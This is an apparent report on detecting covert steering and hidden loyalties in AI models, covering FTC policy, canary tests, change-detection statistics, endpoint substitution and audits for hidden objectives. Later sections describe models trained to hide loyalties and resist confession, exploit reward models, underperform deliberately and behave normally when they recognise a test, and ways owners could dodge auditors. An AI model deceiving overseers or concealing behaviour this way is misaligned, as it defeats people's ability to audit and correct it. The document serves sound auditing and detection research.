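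A company could reduce its liability by disclosing the objective. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) says the disclosure would have to be clear and repeated, and that a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC's category is broader than covert steering because it includes changes that do not benefit the owner. A company that altered its model to avoid discriminating against job applicants could be liable if it did not tell users. The FTC cites Colorado's AI law as an example of a rule that might push companies to make such changes, and suggests that federal law could override it.

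Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Like Lin, they argued that no neutral model exists. They said the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a model should say, and compared the proposal to ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a prominent warning about their hidden ideology. They added that the FTC's examples made the problem worse by singling out efforts to promote "equity" and to correct historical injustices. A later administration could use the same power against answers about climate change or vaccines.

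The technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026) also objected that the draft did not explain how the First Amendment allowed the FTC to use its power over deception in this way. The conservative group America First Legal supported the proposal, arguing that reasonable consumers would not expect a product advertised as useful and reliable to favour liberal positions, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*.

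The lack of a neutral model is a serious objection to any general standard of accuracy, but a weaker one to a narrow rule against lying about instructions. A regulator could establish that somebody had ordered Grok to discuss South Africa, and that xAI had not told users, without deciding what a neutral answer would be. The draft statement did not discuss that case, although Musk has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him. CyberScoop noted that the statement's footnotes mentioned Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration, more than half a dozen times, while Grok appeared only in a footnote citing an advertisement. This selective treatment supports the critics' fear that officials would enforce the policy mainly against companies whose politics they disliked.

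The underlying law could protect some people outside the United States, because it covers foreign commerce that involves important conduct inside the country. An American company that secretly steered users in Brazil might therefore be liable, but a Brazilian regulator would depend on the FTC to bring the case. On 31 August 2026, the official record still listed the FTC document as a proposal with no effective date. It is unclear whether the agency has since adopted a final version.

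## Canaries and repeated tests for silent changes

An audit describes a system only as it was when the auditor tested it. The owner can rewrite the system prompt a week later, and the auditor's records won't show the change. The owner can also show auditors an honest version while everyone else receives a steered one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which examines companies that sell access to language models, lists two such tricks: evading known benchmarks, and randomly sending only some requests to a different model.

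Researchers use the word "canary" for two tools that can expose what an AI company does in secret. One is a planted item, such as a marked file, whose later effect reveals a hidden practice. The other is a fixed set of questions that a tester repeats over time to see whether the answers have changed. Unlike repeated questions, which can only detect a change made after the first round, a planted item can expose a practice that began years ago.

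### Files planted in WeChat

WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent, had 1.15 billion monthly users in late 2019. It censors accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, but earlier research had found no sign that this affected anyone else. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) investigated whether WeChat still examined files that users abroad sent each other. Those files arrived normally, so the researchers had to find another place where examining them would have a visible effect.

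The researchers used WeChat's list of banned files. When WeChat judges a file politically sensitive, it adds the file's hash to the list and blocks any file with a listed hash from reaching China-registered accounts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny edit changes it. WeChat could check a hash instantly but took longer to judge a new document, so a sensitive document got through the first time anyone sent it.

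The researchers wrote a document containing the name of Falun Gong and added random characters to each copy to give it a new hash. They sent a copy to a group of three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers, then sent the same copy to a second group that included a China-registered account. If WeChat blocked the copy immediately in the second group, it must already have analysed the document in the first.

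| Files blocked on reaching a China-registered account | Sent between foreign accounts first | Not sent between foreign accounts first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless images with the hash of a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The second row is weaker evidence than the others because WeChat could sometimes recognise a new sensitive image at once. Even so, the rise from 49 to 60 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The evidence in the third row doesn't depend on statistics. The researchers used a known flaw in MD5, WeChat's hash method, to give harmless images the same hashes as sensitive ones. They sent the sensitive images only between foreign accounts and the harmless ones only to the group with the China-registered account. WeChat had no reason to block the harmless images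 unless it had analysed the sensitive ones.

Recalling a document did not stop WeChat from blocking it later. In ten trials, five with a Belgian account, the researchers sent a document between foreign accounts and recalled it immediately. WeChat still blocked it for the China-registered account an hour later.

The experiment showed that WeChat analysed foreign users' files and used the results to censor people in China. It found no covert steering of the foreign users, whose own messages arrived uncensored. Digital Trends reported that Citizen Lab also found no evidence that the Chinese government had directed the practice. Tencent said it took the findings seriously, but did not answer Citizen Lab's questions about which of its policies allowed the practice.

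The method works only if the hidden practice affects something the tester can observe. If WeChat had analysed the files and merely stored the results, all the documents would have arrived and the researchers would have learned nothing.

### Planting a habit in a language model

A language model has no list of hashes to check, so a planted item has to change how the model behaves. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed a test of this kind at Google. Many AI companies promise not to train their models on documents that business customers upload, and the test looks for signs that a company has broken that promise. It does not itself detect political steering.

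The test concerns reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. A separate program, the reward model, learns from users' ratings which answers people prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The company may train on the questions, answers and ratings, but it breaks its promise if it also trains on the documents.

The auditor first opens ordinary accounts, uploads documents that each contain a rare marker, such as the words "Protocol Marker" followed by random characters, and asks questions about them. Each question includes an instruction to put a meaningless string of capital letters near the start of the answer if the document contains the marker. The auditor then rates answers about marked documents slightly higher when they include the string. If the company trains on the documents, the reward model learns to give higher scores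 to answers with the string when the marker is present, and the chatbot becomes somewhat more likely to produce it in those cases.

After the company updates the chatbot, the auditor takes new documents and makes two versions of each, one with the marker and one without. The auditor asks the same question about both, this time without the instruction, and calculates:

score = average of (log-probability of the string with the marker − log-probability without it)

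A score of zero means the marker makes no difference. In the experiments, models trained on the documents scored about 0.08 on one task, so the marker made the string about 8 percent more likely. The string was still so unlikely that an auditor would rarely see it in an answer, so the test uses the probabilities themselves, which some companies supply to developers.

To measure how well this works, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models to answer questions about documents. Half used the documents in training and half did not, and planted examples made up 1 percent of the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that 10 percent of the rule-abiding models would exceed it. Of the models that broke the rule, 67 percent exceeded the threshold, with an uncertainty interval of 33 to 77 percent. In a second set of 100 models, which summarised meetings, 60 percent of the rule-breakers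 exceeded it. An older method, which checks whether a model has memorised a random string, caught 10 percent of the rule-breakers, no better than chance.

Published datasets for this kind of training contain roughly 31,000 to 144,000 examples, so 1 percent is about 300 to 1,400 rated conversations. A determined auditor could produce that many. But a company may filter or dilute its data before training, and the signal disappeared when planted examples fell to 0.1 percent of the data. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a commercial chatbot.

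### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of companies break the rule. Of 1,000 companies, 50 are guilty and the test flags about 34 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged company is guilty is therefore

(0.67 × 0.05) ÷ (0.67 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.0335 ÷ 0.1285 = 26 percent

Chen and colleagues report a much higher figure, 87 percent, because half the models in their experiment broke the rule. An auditor who applied that figure to a real company would be assuming that half of all companies break the rule.

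Two independent positive results are much stronger evidence:

(0.67² × 0.05) ÷ (0.67² × 0.05 + 0.10² × 0.95) = 0.0224 ÷ 0.0319 = 70 percent

Repeated tests are hard to make independent. If a model links the marker to the string by accident, repeating the test with the same marker will probably repeat the false alarm. If every result recurred, the second test would add no information and the probability would stay at 26 percent. The auditor should therefore plant new markers and strings and wait for the company to train the model again.

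Repeated negative results may also be less reassuring than they look. In the experiment, some rule-breaking models seemed to produce a strong signal, while others seemed indistinguishable by the test from models that followed the rules. A company whose model is in the second group might pass every time.

A lower false-positive rate would help more than a second test. When Chen and colleagues tightened the threshold to a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate hardly fell. If that result held up, a single positive would mean a 78 percent chance of a breach. But they had only 50 rule-abiding models, and 1 percent of 50 is half a model, so they would need to train hundreds more to measure the rate properly.

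### Watching a certified model

Detecting a later change in a chatbot's answers requires repeated questions instead of planted ones. Suppose a regulator has approved a model and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed since, but can now only send it questions. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for this situation.

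An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable because the regulator will want to test repeatedly. If the regulator runs a new test at the 5 percent level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent, even if the model never changes. With daily tests, a false alarm within the year would be almost certain.

The new test needs a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. It tries to reject the hypothesis that the scores of the approved and current versions follow the same distribution, or differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε. The test measures the evidence against this hypothesis as a gambler's winnings.

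The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each prompt in turn. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each version's score into a number between −½ and ½. It learns to give higher numbers to scores that are more typical of the approved version. The gambler's wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + approved version's number − current version's number) ÷ exp(ε)

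If the numbers are 0.10 and 0.04 and the tolerance is zero, wealth rises by 6 percent. If the model has not changed, either number is equally likely to be larger, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the model has changed, the network learns to recognise the difference and the wealth tends to grow. A positive tolerance works like a fee on every bet, so only differences larger than the tolerance are profitable.

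The regulator declares a change when the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 percent limit therefore holds however long the betting continues, so the regulator can check the wealth after every prompt. If the wealth grew by a steady 1 percent per prompt, for example, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

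Richter and colleagues tested this on models from Meta, Google and Mistral whose safety training they had partly undone. The test detected almost 80 percent of the slightest changes they tried within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes needed fewer prompts. False alarms on unchanged models stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts. In a separate trial on translation quality, the test nearly always distinguished two different models within about 100 prompts.

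The test's main weakness for detecting covert steering is that the regulator must decide in advance which behaviour to score. A test that scored attitudes to China would not detect that a model had begun defending its owner's tax arrangements. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase.

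### A test for ideological steering

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, took a method that other researchers had built to detect copied system prompts and used it to look for ideological steering. The method needs no score for political bias. The tester asks a few general questions about religion or politics many times and repeats them later. The tester then uses an embedding model to convert the answers into lists of numbers, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum did, averages the lists for each round, and measures how similar the two averages are.

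Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so the averages will never match exactly. To find out how much difference to expect by chance, the tester mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of splits in which the two groups were no more similar than the real rounds were. If it is below 0.05, the tester counts the difference as a change.

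The researchers simulated steering by adding a sentence or two to a system prompt.

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
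| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| A conservative Christian outlook | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most impressive because the prompts told the models to let the belief guide their answers without mentioning it, and the questions were about politics in general rather than the conspiracy theory. The perfect result for Grok is weaker evidence because all 37 trials used the same altered version of Grok's published prompt. Kröger and Barkett could not test the prompt behind the "white genocide" answers of May 2025 because xAI never released it.

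A positive result shows that the answers changed but not that they moved towards an ideology. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger the underlying method. People or judge models would still have to read the two sets of answers and decide what had changed. The study covered only changes to system prompts and did not solve the problem of false alarms from frequent testing. Testers could combine the two approaches by scoring answers for political slant and feeding the scores into the betting test.

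### Is it the advertised model?

A silent change can also replace the whole model. Developers usually reach a model by sending requests to an address called an endpoint, and they rely on the company that runs it to tell them which model they are using. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. They ran Meta's published weights themselves, collected answers from both sources and counted how often two answers had the same fragment of text in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the models probably differ.

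Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. The explanation may be ordinary cost-cutting, since many companies save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits, which slightly changes the answers. When no published weights exist, the tester can compare new answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint, which makes the method a repeated canary.

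Later methods made constant monitoring affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next fragment of text. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

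They found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. When they asked four companies about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs only text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to its weights is enough to make it give the same word every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored endpoints changed. A public log confirmed one case, in which the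 host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

Substitution matters especially to people abroad because the owners of leading models do not serve every country. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran, so resellers provide access instead. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers stress that a difference in behaviour does not prove substitution and that even a match with another model does not prove intent.

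Someone who found political bias in a model accessed through such a reseller could easily blame the wrong company. At least 187 academic papers have used these services, so researchers testing for political bias should state exactly how they accessed each model.

Sending only some requests to another model is harder to detect. A test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) detected this about 85 percent of the time when 30 percent of requests went to another model, provided the two models were different enough. But the test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that were supposed to be serving the same model, because of real but ordinary technical differences, so a regulator looking for steering would have had to investigate almost every pair.

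*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish substituted models from technical differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A technical difference tends to shift the whole batch of answers, so the method corrects for any shared shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. The method is better suited to detecting substituted models than steering, because a slanted answer in the model's usual style might not be surprising.

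### Updates, recognisable questions and missing baselines

Most alarms will have nothing to do with politics. Companies update their models, fix security holes, move to new computers and make mistakes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16 percent of requests to one model at the peak. Like the break in X's engagement data, an alarm shows when something changed but not why. A regulator with legal powers can use the date to demand that day's settings log instead of searching a year of records.

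A tester without such powers can run the same test on unrelated subjects. If answers about cooking, football and Brazilian politics all shift on the same day, the likely explanation is a general update. If only the answers about Brazilian politics shift, the tester has much more reason to investigate.

The owner can also learn to recognise the questions. A single letter "x" that arrives every hour is easy to spot, and an owner could keep the old model running just to answer it. Chauvin and colleagues reply that treating their letter differently would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for a company that is saving money, but weaker for an owner that is secretly influencing an election and already has far more to lose from exposure. Some models can also recognise tests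 without help from their owners.

Changing the questions each time would keep the owner from recognizing them, but new questions have no earlier answers to compare against. *KBF* (2026) addresses this for resellers by using harmless, replaceable questions and comparing the suspect service with the official one at the same time. When the owner is the suspect, no trusted official service exists. The tester could instead ask 2,400 questions at the time of approval, then repeat each one once, 100 a month for two years. The owner would still have the original 2,400 in its logs, so the tester should spread them across many ordinary accounts and mix them with everyday requests.

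Ordinary accounts also help detect whether the owner gives auditors a special version of the system. The tester can ask the same questions on the same day through the account the owner provided for the audit and through accounts in the affected country that the owner cannot identify as the tester's. A consistent difference would show that the auditors were not testing what the public receives, once the tester had ruled out announced local restrictions and differences in subscription plans. Detecting small differences would require many questions.

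The choice of baseline can hide a gradual change. Suppose a regulator allows a shift of 2 percentage points and adopts each approved update as the new baseline. An owner could then move the answers by 1 point in each of ten updates, for a total of 10 points, without triggering an alarm. The regulator can detect this by also comparing every version with the first one.

Repeated tests cannot detect steering that has been present since a chatbot's release, because the slanted answers become the baseline. The tester then needs a reference from outside the service, such as answers from rival companies' models. The model's published weights can also provide a reference, but only for detecting steering that the owner added outside the weights.

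## Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

An auditor who has no earlier answers or outside reference to compare a model's answers against has to search the model itself. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't easily tell whether the model has no hidden loyalty or they missed it.

Researchers therefore plant behaviours in models and measure how often auditors find them. The higher this detection rate, the stronger the evidence a clean report provides. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a secret loyalty (an undisclosed, deliberately installed tendency to serve a particular actor) and that the auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 90 percent of planted loyalties, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they find only 20 percent, it lowers the chance to about 8 percent.

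### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at Anthropic. One group prepared a model whose hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models supposedly scored highly, even if users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model exploited 52 invented flaws in these programs. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

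Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the supposed flaws and identify more than 90 percent of them.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
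| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many components, called features, which often correspond to recognisable subjects. A single researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One responded to text about flaws in reward models, and the researcher used it to find the documents that had taught the model about those flaws. They made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts the team had received, or one in 10,000. Team 2 found the same documents by cataloguing strange answers and following related features.

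Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The team started answers with a private note about what the model should not mention, and the completions kept referring to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when it found the documents through an invented person's name that happened to recur in them. Team 4 identified less than 15 percent of the behaviours and never found their cause.

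The auditors who succeeded did so because they had the training data. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, overstates the role of the weights when it concludes that auditors succeeded only when they had both. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, and Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary semantic search could have replaced Team 1's tool. The training data also made the task unrealistically easy, since it stated the secret in plain words. An owner steering a foreign public could remove such documents from the sample it gave to auditors.

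### AuditBench

Four teams are too few to measure a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could repeat the exercise thousands of times. The study prepared 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One group of models gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, another casts doubt on AI regulation when users ask about specific laws, and a third subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy.

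Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

The investigator was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that could converse with the model and, in most runs, use one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it had to submit ten guesses, and another program counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The design required 16 runs for each model in each of 13 configurations, or 11,648 runs in total.

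| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Configurations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 35.5% |
| Prefilling; making the model write the user's next message; making it continue plain text | 3 | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a second model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time | 3 | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in prepared scenarios | 1 | 30.9% |
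| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | 1 | 22.3% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage confession; activation oracles; sparse autoencoders; the logit lens | 4 | Mixed |

An activation oracle is a second model that describes the first model's internal activity in words, and the logit lens shows which words a model would be most likely to output, based on its calculation so far. Activation oracles and the alteration that encouraged confession each worked better than ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The other two tools in that row helped little.

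The best tools therefore needed control over the model's input and output formats, but not access to its weights. Many commercial services don't allow that control, because they offer no way to prefill an answer or make the model write as the user.

Such a tool can expose an activation condition. In one successful case, the investigator had models that praised Anthropic's researchers write user messages, and the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. Using this tool and a second model that wrote the prompts, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour through ordinary conversation.

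Success rates differed greatly between types of model, which the averages don't show. Assisted text continuation succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with models trained on documents. With models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a secretly steered commercial model would resemble.

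The models loyal to Russia were hard to investigate without special tools. In their March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that ordinary prompting often failed to reveal the preference at all. This loyalty was one of six behaviours the researchers used while developing their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on an unfamiliar loyalty.

The scoring was also generous. An investigator that names ten possible behaviours, one of them correct, has not established which one the model has. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

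### Why good evidence did not produce an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by checking whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigations.

The investigator sometimes barely used the tools it was given. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose words that the model being tested would probably have written anyway. Having a second model generate the prompts helped largely because the investigator no longer had to make these choices.

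Other tools distracted the investigator from productive work. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Models altered to be more honest reported faults they did not have, which created false leads.

The investigator also misread correct evidence. Petri's reports on one model described enthusiasm that grew as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator called it sycophancy. A human auditor could make the same mistake with a political loyalty. Answers that are gentle towards Russia might look like general caution about war unless the auditor also asks about comparable conflicts that don't involve Russia.

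### Retraining a copy of the model

Access to the weights also lets an auditor train a copy of the model and see how it responds. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to make a model describe its own behaviours. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of one original model, then trained a small add-on that made the copies report what they had learned. They could attach the same add-on to other models derived from that original.

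With the add-on, the investigator succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. The comparison appears to use AuditBench's original results. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected an error in some models' training data and repeated their tests. Their best black-box tool now reaches 58 percent, so the add-on's advantage may be very small.

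The add-on also produces false reports. In a test on two models that deliberately underperformed, such behaviour appeared in 33 percent of the reports, but it also appeared in 16 percent of the reports from models without it. The add-on worked less well when the original model already had the behaviour. Correct reports fell from 22 to 8 percent for one behaviour and from 26 to 10 percent for another. This matters for covert steering because an owner that steers a model from the start may leave the auditor without an unsteered original.

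Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use retraining to test a specific suspicion. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains a copy of the model on them, allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less change than one that does not. The auditor calculates:

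recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Changing up to 5 percent of the trainable weights recovered 0.64 of that behaviour. The figure was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model.

To use Kane and colleagues' method, an auditor must know what behaviour to look for but does not need to know when it appears. This would suit a search for political loyalties, because the auditor could prepare examples favouring one government and matching examples favouring others. Kane and colleagues have not shown that the method works for this purpose. It separated seven AuditBench models from an unmodified model, but the model loyal to Russia was not among the seven. They also did not compare it with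 other methods in a realistic audit. One practical advantage is that an owner could offer the kind of training the method uses through its servers, without handing over the weights.

### What changes when the auditor has a suspect

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, examined how much an auditor needs to know in advance to find a hidden loyalty. They tested models that were secretly loyal to one politician and showed it only under narrow conditions. Using five prompting techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, they collected 150 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives the range of results for their four main models.

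| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both | 5% to 17% |

Knowing the activation condition helped the auditors only when they also knew the principal, the actor the model served. Even then, most answers did not reveal the loyalty. An auditor needs only one revealing answer to start an investigation, but must be able to recognise it. A judge model flagged 106 answers across the study as revealing the loyalty, but human reviewers confirmed only 71. Models often invent a secret loyalty when pressed about one, so a confession proves little unless its details match other evidence.

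Lamerton and Roger also used Petri to hold longer conversations. At level five, human readers found apparently loyal behaviour in 40 percent of conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70 percent of those with the same model before a loyalty was planted. Counting such conversations would therefore have made the version without a planted loyalty look more suspicious.

Comparing matched principals helps with this problem. The auditor repeats the same test with the names of similar politicians and checks whether the model favours one of them more than the rest. When Lamerton and Roger did this with their middle-sized model, 18 percent of 50 answers showed loyalty to the true principal, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four alternatives. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the true principal's nine answers compare with four for the closest alternative, and chance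 would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. A Petri test that did not reveal the activation condition found no meaningful difference between the politicians.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model rate 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very concerning).

| Share of planted conversations in the data | Planted conversations among those rated 5 |
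|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

The inspector was not told the principal or the condition, but it gave its highest rating to some planted material every time. A random sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 planted conversations, so fewer than half of them received that rating. The inspector also gave it to two innocent conversations in each sample, or about 2 percent of the innocent ones. At that rate, people would have to read roughly 20,000 of every million innocent conversations.

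The planted conversations in this study also contained extreme material that would worry almost any reader. Thousands of polite answers that were slightly too favorable to a government would be much harder to spot. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare training data that passes inspection.

### The cost of a search

An auditor without a suspect could test every plausible principal under every plausible activation condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each pair. With 40 principals and 100 conditions, the total is:

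40 × 100 × 20 = 80,000 conversations

They consider an exhaustive search prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. Whether it is depends on the auditor's budget, since an AI auditor can hold the conversations. At an invented price of 50 cents per conversation, including grading, 80,000 conversations would cost $40,000, much less than the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 or more. The harder problem is writing the list, because the search covers only the pairs somebody thought of.

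Principals are easier to list than activation conditions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to the training systems would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. With 2,000 principals, the same search would take 4 million conversations. The conditions have no natural limit, since a model might respond to a border dispute, a user's profession, or a combination of the two.

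At a 5 percent significance level, about 200 of the 4,000 pairs would look suspicious by chance in a model with no hidden loyalty, but retesting those 200 adds only 4,000 conversations. The auditor can compare each principal with the other 39 under the same condition, so there is no need to collect a separate set of comparisons.

An auditor who already has a specific suspicion needs to run far fewer conversations. If a leaked memo names one minister, the auditor can test that minister and four comparable politicians under all 100 conditions, which takes 10,000 conversations. If the training data then narrows the conditions to ten likely subjects, the total falls to 1,000.

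Access to the weights could also narrow the search. Kane and colleagues' method might replace the 100 conditions with one set of training experiments for each principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests examining whether a model's internal activity gives one person or organisation more influence over its actions than it gives similar people or organisations. Loyalty is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, since a model has learned far more about an American president than about most other politicians.

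### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way with an auditor as with the public. If it behaves normally whenever it recognises a test, the auditor sees the loyalty less often:

visible rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose the loyalty appears in 40 percent of relevant conversations, but the model recognises 95 percent of tests and hides the loyalty in those. Testers would then see it in 2 percent of relevant test conversations. Twenty conversations would give a 33 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95 percent chance would require about 150. The search above would grow from 80,000 conversations to about 600,000.

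Lamerton and Roger's 2026 results show that an audit can differ widely from other measurements of the same model. Three of their models favoured the principal in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of prepared conversations that met the activation condition. When Petri tried to create such conversations, knowing both the principal and the condition, it produced the behaviour in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 attempts. The condition that auditors learned at level three included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test, so Petri may not have played a convincing user. Lamerton and Roger's other explanation is that the loyalty was unusually narrow and did not carry over well to unfamiliar conversations. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

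Retraining a copy may get around the problem because the auditor does not have to fool the model. Kane and colleagues tested this on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless versions, but limited retraining distinguished all five. But the researchers knew which behaviour to look for in each model and had a harmless version for comparison. An auditor of a commercial model would often have neither.

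### Whether laboratory models resemble real ones

All these detection rates come from models that researchers prepared for these tests, and a real loyalty might be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, specialised training like theirs leaves recognisable traces inside a model. A bias that an owner introduced gradually, through many ordinary training decisions, might not leave such distinct traces. In the auditing game, the explicit documents made the search easier, but the model's special training to hide its objective may have made the search harder than in a typical case.

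The planted behaviours are also simpler than some of the loyalties that worry researchers. A LessWrong comment in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes a model that subtly favours somebody from one that plans how to advance that person's interests. Finding the simpler behaviour is weak evidence that the same tools would catch a model that adapts its plans to the auditor.

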